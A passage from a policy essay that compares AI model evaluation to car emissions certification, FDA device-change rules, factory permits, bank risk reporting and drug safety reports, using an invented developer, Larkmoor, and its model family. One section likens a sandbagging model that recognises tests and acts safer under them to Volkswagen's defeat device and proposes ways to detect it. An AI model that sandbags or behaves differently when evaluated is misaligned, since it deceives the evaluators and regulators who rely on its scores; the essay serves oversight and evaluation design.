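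The car that emits the most of one pollutant may not emit the most of another, so the maker can choose a different car for the fuel-vapour test, based on parts such as the fuel tank. For cars under the older Tier 3 standards, the maker must also identify which test car would emit the most carbon monoxide at 20°F (about −7°C) and which would emit the most hydrocarbons, and test both if they are different cars. Larkmoor similarly chose its attack-trained version for cybersecurity and Lark helpful-only for biology.

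A maker can also ask EPA to put cars in one test group that would normally belong in separate ones. EPA's conditions are a useful model for deciding whether Lark Mini can share Lark's results:

| What the carmaker must provide | Equivalent for Lark Mini |
|---|---|
| Substantial evidence that all the cars have similar emissions | Similar scores to Lark on the same tests, in every risk domain |
| Evidence that parts will last equally well | Evidence that Mini's refusals hold up as well as Lark's against fine-tuning and repeated jailbreak attempts |
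| Enough data from cars in use, with tracking and clear responsibility for recalls | Monitoring on every deployment route, and a named person who can withdraw Mini |
| A statement that every car meets the strictest standard in the group | The safeguards that the most dangerous version in the family needs |

The comparison with cars is weakest in how products are grouped. Engineers understand how engine size and cylinder layout affect emissions, so cars that share these features should have similar emissions. Nobody has a comparable list of features for AI models. Two versions from one pre-training run can differ greatly after specialist training, and a model's rank can change from test to test. A carmaker can often pick its worst car by engineering judgment, while Larkmoor had to run small tests on four candidates before it could choose.

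EPA also limits each pollutant to a measurable amount. An AI developer has to decide for itself what score would mean a model could help a novice make a weapon, so testing even a well-chosen worst case may not show whether the family is safe.

### When a carmaker adds or changes a model

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Carryover of certification data* lets a carmaker submit emissions data from a similar certified car instead of testing a new one, if those data represent an equal or worse case for every relevant pollutant. The EU Code's reference-model rule is more flexible in this respect, because a developer can rely on an older model when assessing cyberattack risk even if it cannot do so for biological risk.

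The Code of Federal Regulations' *Addition of a vehicle after certification* requires a maker that adds a new car line to a certified test group to run any tests EPA would have required if the car had been in the original application. Larkmoor could apply the same rule when it launches Lark Mini six months after the assistant, so that the later launch date makes Mini's assessment neither lighter nor heavier.

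A smaller alteration within an existing car line is a "running change". The maker tells EPA about the change by the time it enters production, and can start building the altered cars once it has determined, through engineering analysis, tests or both, that they will still meet the standards. EPA may then ask for test data, which the maker must supply within 30 days unless EPA grants more time. If the maker misses the deadline, or EPA finds that the cars don't meet the standards, the maker must reverse the change immediately. By using this procedure, the maker also agrees to recall and repair any failing cars at its own expense.

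Running changes would suit small updates to Lark, since Larkmoor can restore the old version on its own servers within hours, but not updates to Wren, whose downloaded weights it cannot recall. Even for Lark, the procedure should apply only to changes that are unlikely to matter. A month of slightly dirty exhaust does limited damage, but an attacker could do irreversible harm with a more capable model in that time. Partly for this reason, the EU Code is stricter and requires a developer to finish assessing a deliberate material change before release.

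EPA also checks its predictions against cars on the road. The rule that introduced this system (EPA, 1999) required manufacturers to test samples of customers' cars when the cars were about one and four years old. EPA estimated that, even with these tests, the rule as a whole would save manufacturers about $55 million a year. Larkmoor could copy this by regularly testing Lark through an ordinary customer account, although one year would be far too long to wait for the first check.

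### The Volkswagen case

A product can behave differently under test than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of two Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

In September 2015, EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official tests from signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests but reduced their effect in ordinary driving, when emissions rose to up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. EPA argued that its certificates did not cover the US cars because Volkswagen had not described the software in its applications.

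US rules call such a feature a defeat device. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices*, EPA can test cars for one in any conditions that drivers would reasonably meet in normal use. If EPA investigates a design, the Code requires the maker to show that the car does not needlessly weaken its emission controls outside the official test.

An AI model that sandbags creates the same problem, because the evaluator sees a safer product than users will get. Evaluators can adapt the road test by giving one model the same task twice, once in an obvious test and once in a setting that looks like ordinary work. If the model does much better in the second setting, its official score is too low. Both runs should use the same weights, tools and token limits, since changing any of these could also affect the result.

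Finding the cause is harder in an AI model than it was at Volkswagen, where engineers wrote the software deliberately and investigators could look for code and records that explained it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its weights contain no readable instruction to do so. Road tests also work because a car emits exhaust on every journey, whereas a model might show a dangerous ability only when someone asks for it. Watching ordinary customers use Lark would therefore reveal little about what it could do for an attacker.

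A developer could also mislead evaluators without sandbagging, by giving them a version with stricter filters than customers get. Checking that the tested version matches the one on sale would expose this, but not a model that detects tests and behaves differently during them, because the weights would be identical.

### When a changed medical device needs a new review

FDA clears many medical devices for the US market after a "510(k)" submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker needs a new clearance for a later change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or that greatly alters its intended use.

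FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) turns this rule into a procedure:

1. The maker asks why it is making the change. If it wants to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, or to fix a known risk, it probably needs a new submission.
2. If not, it lists every new risk and every change to an existing one, including side effects. A new way of sterilising a device might damage its material, for example.
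3. If it decides that no submission is necessary, it repeats the routine tests from the original design. An unexpected result means it has to reconsider.
4. It records the decision and the reasons for it.

If the second step showed that the change could have a significant effect, the maker must still file a submission, even if the test results are good. When the maker makes several changes at once, it must assess them both separately and together.

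This procedure suits changes to an AI model's tools, users or safeguards, because a developer can often predict their likely effects. It suits further training less well, because Larkmoor might see no new risk in a set of customer emails and still find that training on them had weakened Lark's refusals. For changes to the weights, Larkmoor should therefore run its short tests first and use the results in the risk assessment. It should also depart from FDA's first step in an emergency. If a jailbreak is spreading, Larkmoor should strengthen its filter at once and assess the new filter afterwards.

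FDA's examples of changes to a device's label are useful for judging changes in who can use a model and how:

| Change to the device | New submission? | Similar change to Lark |
|---|---|---|
| From prescription to over-the-counter sale | Likely | Opening the security edition to the public |
| From over-the-counter to prescription sale | Unlikely | Limiting the assistant to vetted customers |
| From single use to repeated use | Likely | Letting a chat assistant work on one task for days |
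| From three cleared uses to two of them | Unlikely | Removing a tool that the tests included |

In the first row, FDA asks for a new review even though the device may be the same, because instructions that are clear enough for a doctor may not be safe for a lay user. A change of users can matter even more for AI, since the new users can include attackers as well as beginners.

FDA also specifies that the maker has to compare the changed device with the version in the most recent clearance, even if the maker has altered the device several times since. Otherwise a company could make a catheter slightly thinner each year until it was much weaker than the one FDA had reviewed. Larkmoor's fixed baseline detects the same kind of drift. Once the cumulative effect of the changes could be significant, the maker has to submit a new 510(k).

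That submission should also describe earlier changes that did not need clearance on their own, if they concern matters that a first submission would have covered. AI developers could do the same in a Model Report, so that readers see all the differences from the last fully tested version, not just the one that prompted the update.

The words "could significantly affect" have caused disputes for decades. In 2011, FDA tried to replace its 1997 guidance. According to Sidley (2017), a law firm, manufacturers strongly objected that the new text would greatly increase the number of submissions, and Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it in 2012. AI regulators could meet the same resistance if they demanded a full assessment after every minor update. But whether a threshold is too strict depends on both the number of submissions it requires and the number of dangerous changes a looser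 one would miss.

### Approving future changes in advance

A company that updates its medical device every month would struggle to get a new clearance each time. In December 2022, Congress expressly authorized FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes before making them. If a later change follows the approved plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to file a new submission. FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) added these plans to the agency's regulations.

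FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this idea to devices that contain AI, such as software that reads medical scans. A plan describes the planned changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. In an earlier edition (December 2024), FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes and linking each to its own test and pass mark.

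Larkmoor could write a similar plan for updates that train Lark on customer-service conversations:

| Part of the plan | What Larkmoor writes |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Up to 20 updates a year, each using at most 10^23 FLOP, with no security or biology data |
| Testing and release | Compare each update with the last fully assessed version on one cyber and one biology benchmark; release it only if both results rule out a rise of more than five points and the refusal tests show no decline |
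| Assessment of benefits and risks | Better customer service, but possibly weaker refusals; how the tests would detect this and who can restore the old version |

The plan's usefulness depends on the size of the benchmarks. Suppose each has about 435 tasks, and the updated and older versions get different results on 10% of them. An update that did not change Lark's ability would pass each benchmark about 95% of the time, and both about 90% of the time. About two of 20 such updates would therefore fail and need a fuller assessment, not counting any that failed only the refusal tests.

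Larkmoor must not simply adjust a failed update and retest it until it passes. An update that really raises the cyber score by five points has a 5% chance of wrongly passing that benchmark. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. FDA lists failure to meet the agreed criteria as a possible deviation from the plan, and a device maker cannot treat a change that deviates from the plan as approved. Selling a device with such a change is generally illegal, and FDA can seize the devices or ask a court to stop the sales.

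The plan is also hard to change without a new review, so a maker cannot easily lower the pass mark after a disappointing result. When a company uses a device with a plan as the comparison for a new 510(k), it must use the version that FDA cleared before any of the planned changes, so those changes do not shift the baseline. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

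The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes to high-risk systems. Article 43(4) applies it to systems that continue to learn after release, as long as the technical documentation describes the changes. By contrast, a new operating system or software architecture may require a new assessment, for example, under Recital 128. The outside check can be weaker than FDA's, because providers of many high-risk systems do the conformity assessment themselves.

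Pacchiardi and colleagues consider extending this approach to general-purpose models, such as one that keeps learning from its users' feedback. They doubt that anyone can predict the effects of fine-tuning. They also point out that the Act defines a substantial modification partly by a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have.

The unpredictable effects of fine-tuning matter less under a plan like FDA's. Larkmoor would agree on the test and the pass mark beforehand, then test every update before release, so it would not have to promise that an update will raise Lark's cyber score by less than five points. This would not reduce the number of short tests, but Larkmoor would no longer have to argue about each update's importance after seeing the results.

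Lark's lack of an intended purpose is harder to overcome. A device that detects tumours has a defined use, so its maker can test the updated version on scans from the kinds of patients it will be used for. Lark can do thousands of things, and an update might make it more dangerous in a way that neither benchmark measures. The plan is therefore safest for narrow, repetitive updates with well-understood data, and would be a poor basis for approving a year of unspecified "capability improvements".

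### Stopping companies from splitting a project

US air-pollution permit rules directly address companies that divide their work to stay below a threshold, a problem the rules for cars and devices barely cover. Under the federal New Source Review programme, a large factory needs a full permit review before a project that would significantly raise its emissions. For nitrogen oxides, the threshold is an increase of 40 tons a year.

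Suppose a factory plans three new furnaces that would each emit 15 tons. Together they would add 45 tons and exceed the threshold, but none would exceed it as a separate project. The company has to review about five years of other emissions increases and decreases at the factory only if a project exceeds the threshold by itself, so splitting the project would avoid that review too.

Under an interpretation that EPA adopted in 2009, the company has to count the furnaces together if they are "substantially related", meaning that they depend on each other technically or economically, or that one would be much less useful without the others. Building them at about the same time is not enough. If three or more years separate two projects, EPA presumes that they are unrelated unless evidence shows otherwise. EPA put the interpretation on hold soon after adopting it and reinstated it in 2018.

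AI laws with computation thresholds would benefit from such a rule. Suppose Tarn fine-tunes Wren in four stages, each using 4×10^24 FLOP. No stage reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for Wren, but together they use 1.6×10^25. If each stage builds on the last and Tarn planned them all for one product, a regulator applying EPA's test would count them as one modification, and Tarn would become a provider. The same reasoning would apply to the two sister companies that each use 6×10^25 FLOP on one model to stay below California's threshold.

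Regulators can also add up the activities of related companies. US vehicle rules let small carmakers use simpler certification procedures. The 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations set the limit at fewer than 15,000 vehicles and engines, counting the sales of related manufacturers together. California's SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their computation.

EPA's test for factories would be less useful for deciding when Larkmoor should test Lark again. Two unrelated projects that add 35 tons each can both avoid a full review, although together they add 70 tons. Likewise, a new tool and a later round of training might be unrelated, yet together make Lark much better at attacking networks. Comparing Lark with a fixed baseline detects this combined effect without anyone having to prove that the changes are related.

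Emissions also add up in a way that capability gains may not. Three furnaces that each emit 15 tons emit 45 tons in total. But specialist training alone might add two points to Lark's cyber score and a code environment alone might add three, while both together add 20 because the training taught Lark to use the environment. Larkmoor has to test the combination, since adding the separate results would miss most of the rise.

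EPA's three-year presumption would also be too generous for AI, where a company may replace its best model within months. And a rule about related projects would not cover three unrelated firms that each modify Wren in turn, because each would act independently and for its own purposes. Yet the last firm would release a model containing all three sets of changes. A regulator could cover this case only by counting all the computation used on the model since its last full assessment, regardless of who used it.

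## Combining results across versions and companies in one report

Larkmoor now has capability results for several versions of Lark, safeguard results for different routes, a separate set of results for Wren, and some information from its resellers and from Tarn. Whoever decides whether the risk is acceptable needs to see these together and know what each applies to. Banks and drug makers have had to combine risk information this way for years, and banks in particular have found it hard.

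### How banks combine risk data

When the financial crisis began in 2007, many banks could not quickly add up their exposure to a risk, because the figures sat in different business lines and legal entities. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), known as BCBS 239, tells the largest banks how to fix this. Its main demands have close equivalents for an AI developer:

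| | What a bank has to do | Equivalent for Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Automate most of the work and check reports against the source records | Link every score to the log of the test run and the weights tested |
| Completeness | Capture all material risks across the group, by business line, legal entity and region | List every version and route, including those of subsidiaries |
| Timeliness | Produce up-to-date figures at a speed that suits the risk, and faster in a crisis | Update the record within hours of a serious jailbreak |
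| Adaptability | Answer unexpected questions, such as the total exposure to a list of countries | Find every product that depends on one filter |
| Ownership | Make business and IT staff responsible for the data throughout its life | Name a person for every entry |

A bank also needs single identifiers or a common naming scheme, and a "dictionary" that gives each term one meaning across the organisation. AI developers could use such a dictionary. Anthropic might have avoided its conflicting descriptions of the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 by using one.

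The Basel Committee says that a bank's legal structure should not affect its ability to combine data. Under that rule, Larkmoor could not leave the helpful-only version of Lark out of its report on the grounds that a subsidiary uses it. A bank planning a large acquisition must also examine the target's risk data first and set a timetable for adding it to its own system. An AI company that buys another developer could do the same with that developer's test records.

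Banks can leave information out only if it is immaterial, meaning it would not have changed anyone's decision. Materiality depends on the type of risk as well as the size of the exposure. By the same standard, a version of Lark with 50 users and no filters could be material even if the assistant has millions of users.

The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply with the Basel Committee's principles for combining and reporting risk data. The Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), based on data from June 2022, found that only two of 31 banks fully complied with every principle, and that no principle had full compliance from all the banks. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports had fallen since 2019, and those for completeness and adaptability had barely changed. Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance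 with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, cites figures from the consultancy PwC showing that the average across all principles rose by only 0.03 points on a four-point scale between 2019 and 2022.

These figures make the banks look somewhat worse than they were. Most had reached at least "largely compliant", the second-highest rating, on most principles, and some of the falls may reflect stricter inspections. But the Basel Committee found old and fragmented computer systems, manual work, underfunded projects, and boards that paid too little attention. Several banks still had no common set of terms.

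The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) reports that banks still struggle to trace data from its origin to its final use, to answer unplanned requests, and to combine figures from subsidiaries in different countries. It gives no new ratings. The European Central Bank also continues to press banks over "long-standing deficiencies" in their risk reporting (ECB, 2025).

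AI developers are younger than most large banks and have far fewer products to track, so they may find this easier. But their products change faster, and a cloud reseller can alter one without changing its name. Larkmoor should start its record with its first model version, since banks' experience suggests that rebuilding a record later takes years.

### How medicines reports cover one substance

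Drug makers keep reporting on a medicine's safety after it goes on sale. ICH, an international body in which medicines regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, set out the format for these reports in *Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report (PBRER)* (2012). EMA's *ICH E2C (R2) Periodic benefit-risk evaluation report* describes the format as a common standard for participating regions, and EUPATI's *Periodic Benefit Risk Evaluation Report [PBRER]* explains that the EU bases its own periodic safety reports on it.

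The report covers all approved uses, doses and forms of an active substance, the ingredient that produces a medicine's effect. If a company sells the same substance as a tablet for one disease and an injection for another, both normally go in one report. A side effect that looks like chance when the company examines either product alone may be clear when it examines both together.

The closest equivalent of an active substance is the large pre-training run that a family of models shares. Suppose three customer fine-tunes of Lark start helping with the same kind of cyberattack. Readers of three separate reports might blame each customer's choice of training data. One report on the whole family would show that the weakness probably comes from Lark itself.

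All the evidence in a medicines report runs up to a fixed date, called the *data lock point*. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether an incident is missing because the company left it out or because it happened after the company finished writing. Larkmoor's report should also have a single cut-off, even though its tests took place on different days. The cut-off must not delay urgent news, such as a serious incident.

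When several companies sell medicines with the same active substance, EU regulators can assess their reports together. The EU publishes a list of substances and reporting dates so that the companies use the same cut-off date for their data. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then examines the reports, and its findings can lead to new warnings on all the products or to their suspension.

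An open-weight model such as Wren would suit this approach. Larkmoor, Tarn and other firms that modify or host Wren could send a regulator their results up to the same date, and the regulator would run a common set of tests on every version. This would show whether a dangerous ability came from Wren or from one firm's changes. It would also cover firms that modify Wren one after another, each staying below the EU's one-third threshold.

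The comparison with medicines has limits. Evidence about one company's version of a drug usually applies to another's because both contain the same substance, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. Regulators also have leverage over a drug company because it needs permission to sell its product, whereas anyone can upload a modified Wren anonymously. A joint assessment could require reports from known commercial firms but would have to sample the other modified versions.

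Merged models would need their own rule. ICH has a section for new safety data on fixed combination therapies, which contain more than one active substance. Similarly, if someone merged Wren with another company's model, the merged model should appear in the reports on both original models.

### Why the results do not add up to one score

The Basel Committee does not require banks to express all risks in a common unit, but it must be clear how each system combined the figures. AI developers have even more reason not to reduce their results to a single number, because their scores depend so heavily on how they ran the test.

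GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, average 81.3%, but no test produced that score. A developer could combine results from different conditions only if it knew how much each condition changed the score, which varies by model and task. It is better to run a small set of tasks on every version with the same software, tools and limits. The developer can then report each version's best result separately, with the conditions that produced it.

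Even when versions are tested under identical conditions, an average can hide how dangerous the most capable one is. In Larkmoor's screening tests, four versions of Lark completed 9, 10, 14 and 6 of 20 simulated attacks, or 49% on average. If Larkmoor added four weak versions that completed two attacks each, the average would fall to 29%, even though an attacker could still use the version that completed 14.

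The maximum is therefore more useful for assessing deliberate misuse, but it becomes less reliable as the number of versions grows. Suppose Larkmoor tests ten equally capable versions, each with a true success rate of 50%. In 20 independent attempts per version, the best will typically score about 13, or 65%, by luck. Larkmoor should test the highest-scoring version again on fresh tasks before reporting that score as the family's true ability. If it cannot, it should keep the original score as a cautious limit.

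An attacker might also combine versions, using Lark Mini to scan thousands of computers cheaply and the full assistant for the difficult steps. Larkmoor couldn't tell what the two can do together from the average or maximum of their separate scores, so it has to test likely combinations directly.

Totals do make sense for harm that builds up through ordinary use. Suppose seriously misleading health advice appears in one in 1,000 conversations in Larkmoor's app and three in 1,000 through the API. With nine million conversations a month in the app and one million through the API, that makes 12,000 such conversations a month (9,000 + 3,000), or 1.2 in 1,000. This figure is a reasonable measure of total harm but a poor measure of the risk from an attacker, who would choose whichever route had the weaker safeguards.

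### What current rules ask for

The Code already requires much of the information that a combined report needs. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory must describe in its Model Report the versions it sells, uses or is about to release, including how their safeguards and risks differ. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and explain how scores compare across versions and test settings. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities.

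Samwald and colleagues also ask for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can check for problems that a score alone wouldn't reveal, such as a broken tool or an unnoticed refusal. Five samples can easily miss such problems. If refusals spoiled 10% of the runs, there would be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five samples contained one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should when an important conclusion depends on a surprisingly low score.

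Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Larkmoor can use these as expiry conditions for individual results. Each update must include a version number and a list of changes, and the signatory must keep supporting documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Larkmoor should therefore archive old entries, so that someone investigating an attack in 2030 can see which version was on sale in 2026 and what Larkmoor knew about it.

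A signatory may write a single report for several models if readers could not understand its work on one model without the others. Larkmoor could do this for Wren and Finch, the reference model it relies on for cybersecurity. A joint report on Lark and Wren would be harder to justify because they come from different pre-training runs and have separate tests. A joint report can reduce repetition, but the signatory must still describe each version.

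STREAM, the 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests, is narrower. When a developer follows it, readers learn how the tested version differed from the released one, which makes each test easier to interpret. They still have to work out which other products the result covers.

STREAM applies to what developers publish, while the full Model Report goes to the AI Office. Neither STREAM nor the Code requires a table that matches every model version and deployment route to a test result.

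### How well system cards meet these demands

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about one 2025 model each. Its findings show how much of the basic information was available:

| Information in the developer's published documents | Developers, of eight |
|---|---|
| Final biology or chemistry tests used the released version | Four: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai |
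| Methods for biology or chemistry tests | Four: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI |
| Any cybersecurity tests | Five: the four above and Meta |
| Tests of autonomous AI research | Three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI appear in both of the first two rows. According to the comparison, Z.ai named the version it had tested but did not disclose the tests, so outsiders could not apply them to that version. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear in any row. The comparison did not examine whether the developers compared scores across versions, which Measure 7.3 calls for.

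Some 2026 system cards do better. Anthropic's joint card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is close to what a combined report should be because it separates capability results from safeguard results. For Opus 5, however, Anthropic published only the highest score from each biology test, so readers cannot compare the model's snapshots.

OpenAI's cards also left customers of GPT-5.4 Pro unable to tell which results applied to it. The GPT-5.3-Codex card listed Irregular's scores from different test software side by side, which made the comparison look more reliable than it was.

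None of these shortcomings proves a breach of the Code, because a company may have given the AI Office more than it published. A non-exhaustive search found no published review that scores 2026 system cards against STREAM, so it is unclear how many would meet that standard.

### Secrets and competition

Attackers can use a good coverage record to decide where to start, for example from an entry showing that nobody has tested Cloud B's filters. Measure 10.2 allows a signatory to remove details from its public summary if publishing them would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Larkmoor should keep the row in the public version and mark the entry "withheld", because readers would think the record was complete if the row were deleted.

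When a report covers several companies, competition law also limits what information they can exchange, even if their stated purpose is safety. Competitors could use test scores for unreleased models, or planned launch dates, to coordinate their releases or prices.

The companies do not have to see each other's results, though. Each could send its own to a regulator or an independent evaluator, which would run the comparison and publish only the shared findings. The Code sets a partial precedent by allowing a signatory to have its outside evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect information the Office gets. Samwald and colleagues also encourage developers to share test methods and infrastructure, which would help create common testing conditions without revealing anyone's scores.

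Sharing methods also creates risks, because leaked dangerous test questions could help an attacker, or end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. A group of companies could keep the questions with one evaluator and share only the software and the rules for running the tests.

### Larkmoor's coverage record

Larkmoor sets a cut-off of 30 November 2026 and gives each version a two-part identifier. The letter and first number identify the weights, and the number after the dot identifies the safeguards, tools and settings. L1.1 and L1.3 therefore have the same weights but may need different safeguard tests. Any change to the weights, safeguards, tools or settings creates a new identifier, so nobody can accidentally apply old results to an altered model.

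In the record, "Lark limit" means the results of the full capability tests, which Larkmoor ran on the attack-trained version for cybersecurity and on Lark helpful-only for biology. All the results are invented. Every entry expires by 31 May 2027, and the last column lists what would make it expire sooner.

| Version | Route | Responsible company | Applicable result | Reason | Earlier expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
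| Lark assistant, L1.1 | API | Larkmoor | Lark limit; API safeguard test | Larkmoor tested this version on this route | Filters or refusal training change |
| Lark assistant, L1.2 | App | Larkmoor | Lark limit; API safeguard test | Same filters as the API; a short check found no difference | The app gains a tool |
| Lark assistant, L1.1 | Cloud A | Larkmoor; Cloud A must report changes | Lark limit; API safeguard test | Requests pass through Larkmoor's filters; sample scores match the API's | Cloud A quantises the model or changes the filters |
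| Lark assistant, L1.3 | Cloud B | Larkmoor; Cloud B for filters and monitoring | Lark limit; Cloud B safeguard test | Cloud B uses its own filters | Cloud B changes its filters |
| Lark assistant, L1.4 | Agency network | Larkmoor; the agency for monitoring | Lark limit; **no safeguard result** | The agency has not yet run Larkmoor's test | Access ends on 15 January 2027 if there is still no result |
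| Lark for security, L1.5 | Vetted access | Larkmoor | Lark limit; tests of vetting and remaining filters | Same weights as the assistant, fewer filters | Filters or admission rules change |
| Lark Mini, M1.1 | API | Larkmoor | Lark limit; Mini's API safeguard test | Mini scored lower at equal cost; its refusals needed a separate test | Larkmoor trains Mini further |
| Lark Mini, M1.1 | Cloud A | Larkmoor; Cloud A must report changes | Lark limit; Mini's API safeguard test | Same filters as the API; sample scores match | Cloud A quantises the model or changes the filters |
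| Lark Mini, M1.2 | Cloud B | Larkmoor; Cloud B for filters and monitoring | Lark limit; Mini's Cloud B safeguard test | Cloud B uses its own filters | Cloud B changes its filters |
| Customer fine-tunes, F1 to F400 | Fine-tuning service | Larkmoor; customers for their data | Lark limit; tests of data screening and of 100 random models | The service blocks specialist biology data; the sample showed no serious weakness | Screening fails, or the service adds a training method |
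| Lark helpful-only, H1.1 | Internal use | Larkmoor; its subsidiary for access controls | Lark limit; monitoring test | The subsidiary stays within the tested computing budget | The subsidiary exceeds the budget or admits a new team |
| Wren, W1.1 | Public download | Larkmoor | Worst-case tests; outside biology evaluation | Users can remove any safeguard | **Cybersecurity result has expired** |
| Tarn's version of Wren, T1.1 | Tarn's product | Tarn | Wren's biology results; Tarn's refusal test | Customer-service training is unlikely to add biology skills; a short check agreed | Tarn retrains it, or Wren's biology results expire |

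The record has two gaps. First, the agency is using the assistant without a safeguard test on its own network. Larkmoor has set a deadline, but until then someone with the authority to cut off access still has to approve the risk. Second, Wren's cybersecurity result expired when a public derivative did far better at simulated attacks than any version Larkmoor had made before release.

Tarn had relied on Wren's cybersecurity result for its own version, so that expiry also leaves Tarn with no valid result for that risk, even though it has not changed its model. A good record should automatically mark any result that depends on an expired one as expired too, because Tarn might otherwise not hear about the problem for months.

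Larkmoor can test the record with a drill, much as supervisors sometimes test a bank by asking for selected risk data at short notice. A regulator could tell Larkmoor that a new jailbreak gets past Cloud B's filters and ask which products it affects. In the record, those are L1.3 and M1.2. If Larkmoor's staff needed a week of emails to find this out, the record would be failing even if every entry was correct.

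### Signs of a faulty record

A reviewer can find many problems without running any tests:

- **A name in place of an identifier.** "Lark (latest)" can mean different weights in March and in May.
- **A missing product.** The reviewer should compare the record with the developer's price list, its resellers' catalogues and its list of subsidiaries.
- **"Same weights" as the only reason for reusing a safeguard result.** This can justify reusing a capability result, but filters and monitoring may differ.
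- **A low capability score with no refusal rate.** The model may have declined the tasks.
- **A result that leads only to another entry.** If Mini's entry relies on the assistant's, and the assistant's relies on an older model's, the reviewer should follow the chain until it reaches an actual test.
- **One average for several versions, risks or test conditions.** The developer should be able to supply the separate scores.
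- **An upper limit from a version that is no longer the strongest.** A specialised fine-tune or a public derivative may have overtaken it.
- **No expiry, or the same expiry condition everywhere.** A filter on a reseller's servers and a set of downloaded weights become out of date for different reasons.
- **A responsible company that does not know it is responsible.** The reviewer can ask Cloud B whether it agreed to report changes to its filters.
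- **No gaps at all.** A developer with many versions and routes will rarely have a current test for every one, so a record without gaps may mean that nobody looked for them.
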